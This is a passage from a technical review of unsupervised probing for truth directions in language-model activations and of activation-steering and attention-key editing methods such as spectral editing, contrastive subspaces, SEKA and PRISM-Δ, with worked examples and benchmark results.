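The last column, τp, is the truth of the statement without its "not". "Bhopal is in India" and "Bhopal is not in India" have the same τp, so t_P cancels in their difference. They also differ in polarity, but that difference has the same direction in every such pair, so centring removes it and the pairs isolate general truth, t_G. "Bhopal is in India" and "Bhopal is in Japan" differ in both τ and τp, so their difference contains the mixture t_G + t_P.

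Schouten and Bloem used all four kinds of statement together. Each of the three columns adds up to zero, so adding the four activations for a city cancels all three features. Solving the eigenproblem gives directions along which this sum varies unusually little. Stacking the differences of all six possible pairs is equivalent. On held-out cities, the first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the version without "not" was true, like t_P, and the third separated them by polarity.

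Schouten and Bloem conclude that Llama-2 encodes truth and polarity in three orthogonal directions. Their informative result is that the same directions work for cities the method hadn't seen. The right angles are not a finding, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen at right angles. The number three is also unsurprising, since four points differ from their average in at most three dimensions. Schouten and Bloem also knew which statements were true when they built the data, and the averages of the four groups should give much the same subspace.

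*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) also uses four inputs per proposition, to check whether a probe stays consistent when a harmful claim is replaced with its safe counterpart.

### Why truth?

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can yield a feature that is consistent under negation, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be. Suppose h is 1 when a question has the property, such as containing an even number of letters, and 0 when it doesn't. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" member and 1 − h for the "No" member has zero loss, because its outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0. The theorem shows only that such a probe exists. Whether a linear probe can compute it, and whether training would find it, depend on the network.

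In their experiments, they added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On the model Chinchilla-70B, the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. PCA of the differences instead predicted which word the prompt contained, as did many runs of contrast-consistent search. In a more natural version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the methods predicted Alice's opinion.

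The word "Banana" doesn't cancel even though it is the same in both members of a pair, presumably because the answer before it affects the activation differently depending on which word follows. Subtracting one average for all the prompts doesn't remove an effect that changes sign between them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes clustering the activations and normalising each cluster separately. This removes the effect if the clusters match the two words, but it would also remove truth if they happened to match the right answers.

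Alice's case is harder because, if she thinks a review is positive, one member of the pair agrees with her and the other doesn't. Agreement with Alice therefore has all the properties the methods search for, and rewarding contrast over variance doesn't help. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in methods with more elaborate consistency conditions, because a model that can simulate many people's beliefs will represent those beliefs consistently too. They also point out that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice.

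Schouten and Bloem reply that finding other features can be an advantage, since the method then works for any binary feature, and that the eigenvalues show when there are several features. This is a good answer if the aim is to check a set of pairs. A researcher who sees two large eigenvalues knows to look at two directions, and can then use a modest number of labelled examples to choose between them.

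The spectrum is less useful for finding truth without labels. Suppose agreement with Alice and truth are uncorrelated and lie in directions at right angles, with values of ±3 and ±1. Their eigenvalues are then in the ratio 18 to 2. The eigenvalue for agreement with Alice stands out, so the spectrum looks like that of a dataset that isolates one feature. If Alice is always right, agreement with her and truth merge into a single direction, and no spectrum can separate them.

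More recent tests give little reason to think that larger or newer models avoid this. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. They added a distracting feature, such as extra punctuation or a character who agrees with the solution, to one solution in each pair at random. The most prominent distractors reduced accuracy the most. Most methods classified political claims by the speaker's political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual accuracy. Combining several unsupervised probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly.

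They also found that the methods do worse when nearly all the training examples have the same answer, and a researcher without labels can't rule out that imbalance. Centring explains at least part of the drop. If "Yes" is right for 99% of the questions, the "Yes" member of almost every pair is also the true one, so subtracting the averages removes most of the difference between true and false along with the difference in wording. The variance left along the truth direction is only 4% of what a balanced set would have.

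## Can the subspaces be used to steer a model?

Once a contrast has found the directions that carry a feature, a researcher can try to change the model's behaviour through them. Most steering methods add a fixed vector v, often a mean difference, to the activation h at every token:

h′ = h + sv

Here s is the strength. A subspace allows a different kind of edit. With P as the projection onto the subspace,

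h′ = h + gPh

multiplies the component of h inside the subspace by 1 + g and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting g to −1 removes the component, and another can then take its place, as in the exchanges of key coordinates.

Suppose the subspace is the first axis and two activations are (3, 4) and (−3, 4). Adding (2, 0) gives (5, 4) and (−1, 4), so both move in the same direction. Rescaling with g = 0.5 gives (4.5, 4) and (−4.5, 4), so each moves further towards the side it was already on. Rescaling leaves an activation of (0, 4) unchanged, so it can strengthen a feature that is already present but can't introduce one.

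### Two separate decompositions

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, rebuild the whole activation from selected directions. For each example they record an activation h for the prompt alone, h⁺ after a good answer and h⁻ after a bad one. They then compute two cross-covariances,

Ω⁺ = E[hh⁺ᵀ],  Ω⁻ = E[hh⁻ᵀ]

and apply an SVD to each separately, without subtracting. From Ω⁺ they keep the directions on the h side with the largest singular values, and from Ω⁻ those with the smallest. The new activation is P⁺h + P⁻h, the sum of the projections onto the two sets. A final step rescales each coordinate so that its overall size across the tokens stays the same.

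The linear version had small effects. With 2,000 pairs of answers from another dataset, it raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-Chat-7B on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 37.0% to 39.4%. The share of free-form answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 43.8%.

The edited model scored 56.2% on BBQ when Qiu and colleagues passed every coordinate of the activations through a bell-shaped function before editing. That function gives z and −z the same value, so converting back can't recover a coordinate's sign. Because the procedure does much more than select directions in activation space, the improvement is not good evidence for the subspace.

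If Ω⁺ and Ω⁻ are decomposed separately, the strongest directions in Ω⁺ may also be just as strong in Ω⁻, because good and bad answers share a language, a topic and a format. Subtracting one from the other addresses this weakness.

### Filtering a steering vector

Xenos and colleagues do subtract, but they use the subspace to clean up a vector and then add that vector in the usual way. For a target class t, such as anger, they compute

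A = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other classes)

where each S is a class's covariance, measured from the mean of all the class means. The weight r plays the same role as α in contrastive PCA. The k leading eigenvectors of A define the projection P, and the steering vector is

v = P(μ_t − μ_G)

with μ_t as the mean of the target class and μ_G as the common centre. They scale v to length 1 and add it at one layer to every token that the model generates:

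h′ = h + s‖h‖v

The strength s is therefore the size of the edit as a fraction of the activation's own length.

Suppose the first coordinate carries anger and the second carries topic, which is either +5 or −5. The angry texts average 2 on anger, and 80% of them have a topic value of +5, so they average 3 on topic. The other classes average roughly zero on both coordinates, so the mean shift is (2, 3), which is mostly topic. If anger also has a variance of 1 and is independent of topic within every class, then S_t has rows (5, 6) and (6, 25), and the other classes' average has rows (1, 0) and (0, 25).

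With r = 1, A has rows (4, 6) and (6, 0). The topic's variance cancels, but the 6s remain because anger and topic shift together in the angry texts. The leading eigenvector still has a cosine of 0.58 with the topic axis, compared with 0.83 for the original shift. With r = 3, the bottom-right entry becomes −50 and the cosine falls to 0.11, so a heavier weight can remove more of a confound than plain subtraction does.

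The dimension k also matters. With k = 2, the subspace in this example would be the whole plane, so the projection would not change the shift. Xenos and colleagues choose k and r separately for each concept, with k between 1 and 32. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, the chosen weights ranged from 0 to 300.

### Results on three models

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, adding the vector at layer 15 in Llama and layer 21 in the other two. The targets were truthfulness (TruthfulQA), 50 AxBench concepts such as fishing or dog training, five personality traits and seven emotions. Language models graded the replies. The scores for Gemma show the general pattern:

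| Method | TruthfulQA (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Principal components | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Spectral editing | 79.7 | 0.24 | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
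| Angular steering | 82.1 | 0.25 | 62.8 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive subspace | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Linear-AcT stretches and shifts each coordinate so that ordinary activations are spread out like the target's. Angular steering rotates the activation within a fixed plane. The contrastive subspace beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, although it led Linear-AcT on personality in Llama by only 83.1 to 82.9. On AxBench, telling the model to include the concept worked better than the subspace on all three models.

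Spectral editing barely changed the emotion scores. One likely reason is that the test prompts ask for stories about everyday activities such as sorting laundry. The model's activations on these prompts probably contain little anger, and spectral editing can't add much because it only keeps or drops parts of the activations.

Only part of the improvement comes from subtracting covariances. Xenos and colleagues changed the ordinary mean difference by measuring the shift from the common centre instead of from a single reference class, and then projecting it onto the subspace found by subtracting covariances. On AxBench, the full method beat the mean difference by 0.36 to 0.47 points. The projection accounted for 0.17 to 0.19 of that, so roughly half of the gain or more came from the new centre alone.

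The projection also doesn't always involve a contrast. In 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model, tuning selected r = 0, which subtracts nothing, so P keeps the directions in which the target class itself lies furthest from the centre.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method because it has k, r and the strength to tune, while most of the competing methods have only the strength. The vote that selects k and r uses the evaluation prompts, and the strength is whichever value scored best. But with k = 32 and r = 1 in every case, the method still beat all the other steering methods in 10 of 12 cases. One exception was Gemma's personality score, which was 76.5 compared with 77.2 for the mean difference.

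Twenty-three people also rated 296 replies for ten AxBench concepts without knowing which method had produced them. They ranked the five methods in the same order as the language model did. The contrastive subspace scored 1.01 out of 2, and no other method scored above 0.66 with either kind of judge. However, human and automatic fluency ratings of single replies correlated at only 0.19, so the automatic fluency scores are better for comparing methods than for judging single replies.

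The other classes don't need to be chosen very carefully. In a test on 20 concepts, adding five to ten random nuisance concepts gave most of the benefit. The score peaked at 20 nuisance concepts and fell at 50, perhaps because a larger pool is more likely to include concepts that resemble the target.

### Editing keys and values

Rescaling has found more use in attention heads. In prompt highlighting, a user marks part of a prompt, and the method makes the model pay more attention to it. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, do this with a method called SEKA, which edits the keys of the marked tokens. For a single projection, the edit and its effect on the logit are

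k′ = k + gPk

qᵀk′ = qᵀk + gqᵀPk

SEKA makes its edit before the head computes attention weights, so it works with fast implementations that never store the full table of weights. On prompts of about 4,400 tokens, it added 0.03 seconds per sample, compared with 1.03 seconds for PASTA, an earlier method that changes the attention weights directly.

SEKA adapts spectral editing to attention keys. It computes keys for the same passage tokens with the passage alone, with a relevant question added, and with an irrelevant question added. It then computes the cross-covariance between the passage-alone keys and the keys from each question condition. It decomposes the two cross-covariances separately, keeping the strongest directions from the relevant condition and the weakest from the irrelevant one. To steer the model, SEKA projects a key onto each set of directions, multiplies each projection by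 its own gain, and adds half of each result to the key. It edits only the attention heads whose keys differ between the two questions by more than a threshold.

*PRISM-Δ* replaces the two decompositions with one. If the rows of H, H⁺ and H⁻ are the keys of N examples in the neutral, relevant and irrelevant contexts, the method computes

ΔC = Hᵀ(H⁺ − H⁻)/N

and keeps the leading left singular vectors, until their squared singular values reach a chosen share γ of the total. It also replaces the threshold on heads with a continuous weight,

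w = log(1 + e^(D − δ))

where D is the average distance between a head's relevant and irrelevant keys and δ is a setting. The edit is k′ = k + gwPk.

A second version, PRISM-ΔV, also edits the values of the marked tokens. This changes the information the head passes on from those tokens, whereas editing the keys changes which tokens the head attends to. PRISM-ΔV computes a separate projection and weight from the values and applies the same formula with a separate gain.

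### What the optimality result proves

*PRISM-Δ* proves that its directions, the first m left singular vectors of ΔC, capture at least as much of ΔC's squared norm as any other m perpendicular directions. It also proves that a direction u contributes nothing to ΔC if Ω⁺ᵀu = Ω⁻ᵀu. Both results hold for any sample because they are general facts about matrices.

The proof involves neither the query nor the model's output. An edit raises an attention logit only if qᵀPk is positive. If qᵀPk is negative, the edit lowers the model's attention to the text the user highlighted.

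It is also unclear which side of ΔC the edit should use. For example, if two neutral keys are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and replacing the irrelevant question with the relevant one always adds (0, 1) to the key, then ΔC has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). Its right singular vector is (0, 1), the direction in which relevance moves the keys. The edit uses the left singular vector, which is (1, 0).

The edit therefore stretches the first coordinate, although relevance affects only the second. Under the proof's definition, the second coordinate even counts as a shared direction. In general, if relevance shifts every key by the same vector d, then ΔC = h̄dᵀ, and the edit amplifies the component along the average neutral key h̄.

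This is an extreme case, because real shifts vary from token to token. But Li and colleagues found heads whose keys moved consistently in one direction when the question became relevant. For those heads, the left singular vectors may describe a typical key more than they describe relevance.

*PRISM-Δ* also compares the leading directions of different heads in Qwen3-4B. Their average absolute cosine was 0.254 without subtraction and 0.068 with it. Random directions give 0.071. Subtraction therefore removes something the heads had in common, but what remains may not represent relevance, since noise would also give a value near 0.071.

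### How much comes from the subtraction?

Both methods were tested on BiasBios, a benchmark in which the model reads a short biography and names the person's occupation. The highlighted text states the occupation. PRISM-Δ built its directions from 100 pairs of questions and passages written by GPT-4o. The second column comes from Li and colleagues, who kept SEKA's selection of heads but replaced its directions with random ones. Where the two papers overlap, their other scores are within 0.2 points of those in the table.

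| Model | Unsteered | Random directions | SEKA | PRISM-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.80% | 86.62% | 90.92% | 92.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.22% | 87.26% | 88.74% | 89.62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.10% | 88.02% | 90.28% | 91.68% |
| Gemma3-4B | 89.90% | 85.60% | 92.42% | 92.90% |
| Gemma3-12B | 91.32% | 91.84% | 93.04% | 92.22% |

On Qwen3-8B, random directions gave more than four fifths of PRISM-Δ's improvement. The result was similar for Qwen3-4B on CounterFact, where the prompt states a new fact that contradicts what the model learned in training. With random directions, the model ranked the new fact above the old one 95.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% without steering and 99.0% with SEKA. The learned directions mattered much more on Gemma3-12B, where random directions reached only 63.1% and SEKA reached 98.9%.

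Random directions can work because stretching a key along any of them tends to lengthen the key. The average of qᵀPk over random m-dimensional subspaces of the head's d dimensions is (m/d)qᵀk, so on average the edit multiplies the highlighted token's logit by 1 + gm/d. This increases attention to the token if the logit was positive.

The ablation in *PRISM-Δ* isolates the subtraction more directly. It combines both kinds of direction with both kinds of head weight on BiasBios:

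| Directions | Head weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decompositions | Equal | 91.44% | 88.50% |
| Subtraction | Equal | 91.42% | 88.22% |
| Separate decompositions | Continuous | 91.52% | 88.90% |
| Subtraction | Continuous | 92.38% | 89.62% |

Subtraction alone did not change the smaller model's score and lowered the larger model's by 0.28 points. With continuous weights, it raised the scores by 0.86 and 0.72 points, respectively. Most of the improvement over the unsteered model requires neither subtraction nor continuous weights, since editing keys with separate decompositions and equal weights already raises Qwen3-4B from 79.80% to 91.44%.

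According to *PRISM-Δ*, the two parts work together because the weights reduce the influence of heads whose contrast is too weak to give reliable directions. The reduction is slight. With δ = 0.08, the setting used here, a head whose keys don't differ at all gets a weight of 0.65, compared with 0.72 for an average head in Qwen3-4B (D = 0.137).

The weights therefore mostly weaken the whole edit, by a quarter to a third. Giving every head a weight of 1 has about the same effect as raising the gain from 0.40 to 0.55, and accuracy declined for gains above 0.50. If the equal-weight versions used the original gain, part of the apparent effect of head weighting may come from the weaker edit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the separate decompositions hardly benefited from the same weights.

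The high value of γ may be another reason subtraction matters so little. On the Qwen models, the BiasBios edits kept 99.8% of ΔC's squared norm. If doing so requires many of the head's 128 dimensions, P is close to the identity matrix, and most ways of choosing the directions would give a similar edit.

Across four benchmarks, the better of the two PRISM versions matched or beat the best competitor in 19 of 20 cases. This comparison excludes AdaSEKA, a version of SEKA that uses more memory and mixes several sets of directions according to the query. AdaSEKA has scores on three of the benchmarks, where it beat SEKA and both PRISM versions in 5 of 15 cases, by up to 3.6 points.

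In the fourth benchmark, the answer is in one of 30 passages, and the edit highlights passages 4 to 25. Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B rose from 45.5% to 51.4%, compared with 49.1% for SEKA. Five of the seven positions tested for the answer are in the highlighted range, so the user already has a good idea of where the answer is. On BiasBios, when a search algorithm chose the highlighted text instead, the same model's accuracy fell from 92.4% to between 86.4% and 90.9%.

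### Fluency and strength

Strong edits damage the text. On BiasBios with Qwen3-4B, a score for the variety of word sequences fell from 4.64 without steering to 3.68 with SEKA and 4.13 with PRISM-Δ. Coherence, rated from 1 to 5 by a language model, fell from 4.28 to 3.15 with SEKA and 3.78 with PRISM-Δ.

*PRISM-Δ* presents value editing as a way to reduce this damage, but the evidence is mixed. Adding the value edits raised the coherence rating from 3.78 to 4.05, but the variety score got slightly worse in all five settings where it was measured.

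Adding vectors to activations may do some of its damage by changing the activations' length. Xenos and colleagues often selected strengths around 0.6 on AxBench. At that strength, a vector at a right angle to the activation makes it 17% longer and turns it by 31 degrees. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) argues that large additions disrupt activations' normally consistent lengths, and proposes an edit that mainly changes their direction. But keeping the length is not enough to steer well, since angular steering keeps it and hardly affected most of the scores above.

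The personality and emotion scores count only steering strengths at which fluency and relevance both reach 85 out of 100. At a stricter limit of 90, the contrastive subspace improved personality scores by 17% over the unsteered models, while Linear-AcT improved them by 25%. Linear-AcT's average leaves out one trait in Gemma because no strength met the limit for it. The contrastive subspace scored highest on emotions at every limit.

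Some damage goes undetected despite these limits. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to add up quarterly profit percentages while the vector pushed it towards the concept of accountability. It explained that the percentages reflected each quarter's accountability for the overall outcome, which would have misled a user who wanted the calculation. The reply still got full marks for fluency and relevance, because the relevance rating only measures whether the text is on topic.

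Damage from steering can also build up over a conversation. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, steering with the contrastive subspace kept the concept present, but the share of replies that were at least somewhat fluent fell from 98% to 83%. The share that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80%, compared with a fall from 36% to 10% with the mean difference. An instruction in the system prompt kept every reply fluent, but the concept faded, so the share that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 91% to 71%.

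### From distinguishing inputs to changing outputs

A direction that distinguishes inputs may not be good for changing outputs. Xenos and colleagues compute their subspaces from activations averaged over texts that the model processes, then add the steering vector while it generates text. A model could use one direction to represent that a text is about fishing and another to make its output about fishing. For punctuation marks in Llama, the best steering strength was zero, so no amount of steering helped.

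The tuning of PRISM-Δ shows the same gap. The selected gains ranged from −0.30 to 6.0, depending on the model and task. The only negative gain, for a task in which Gemma3-12B had to replace gendered pronouns, shrinks the highlighted component instead of strengthening it. The contrast identified directions associated with relevance, but only trial and error showed whether the model needed more or less of them.

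The subspaces also depend on the task. When *PRISM-Δ* reused the CounterFact projections on BiasBios, with the gain tuned for BiasBios, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.42%, less than a point above the result with random directions. The same transfer lowered Gemma3-4B's accuracy by only 1.82 points.
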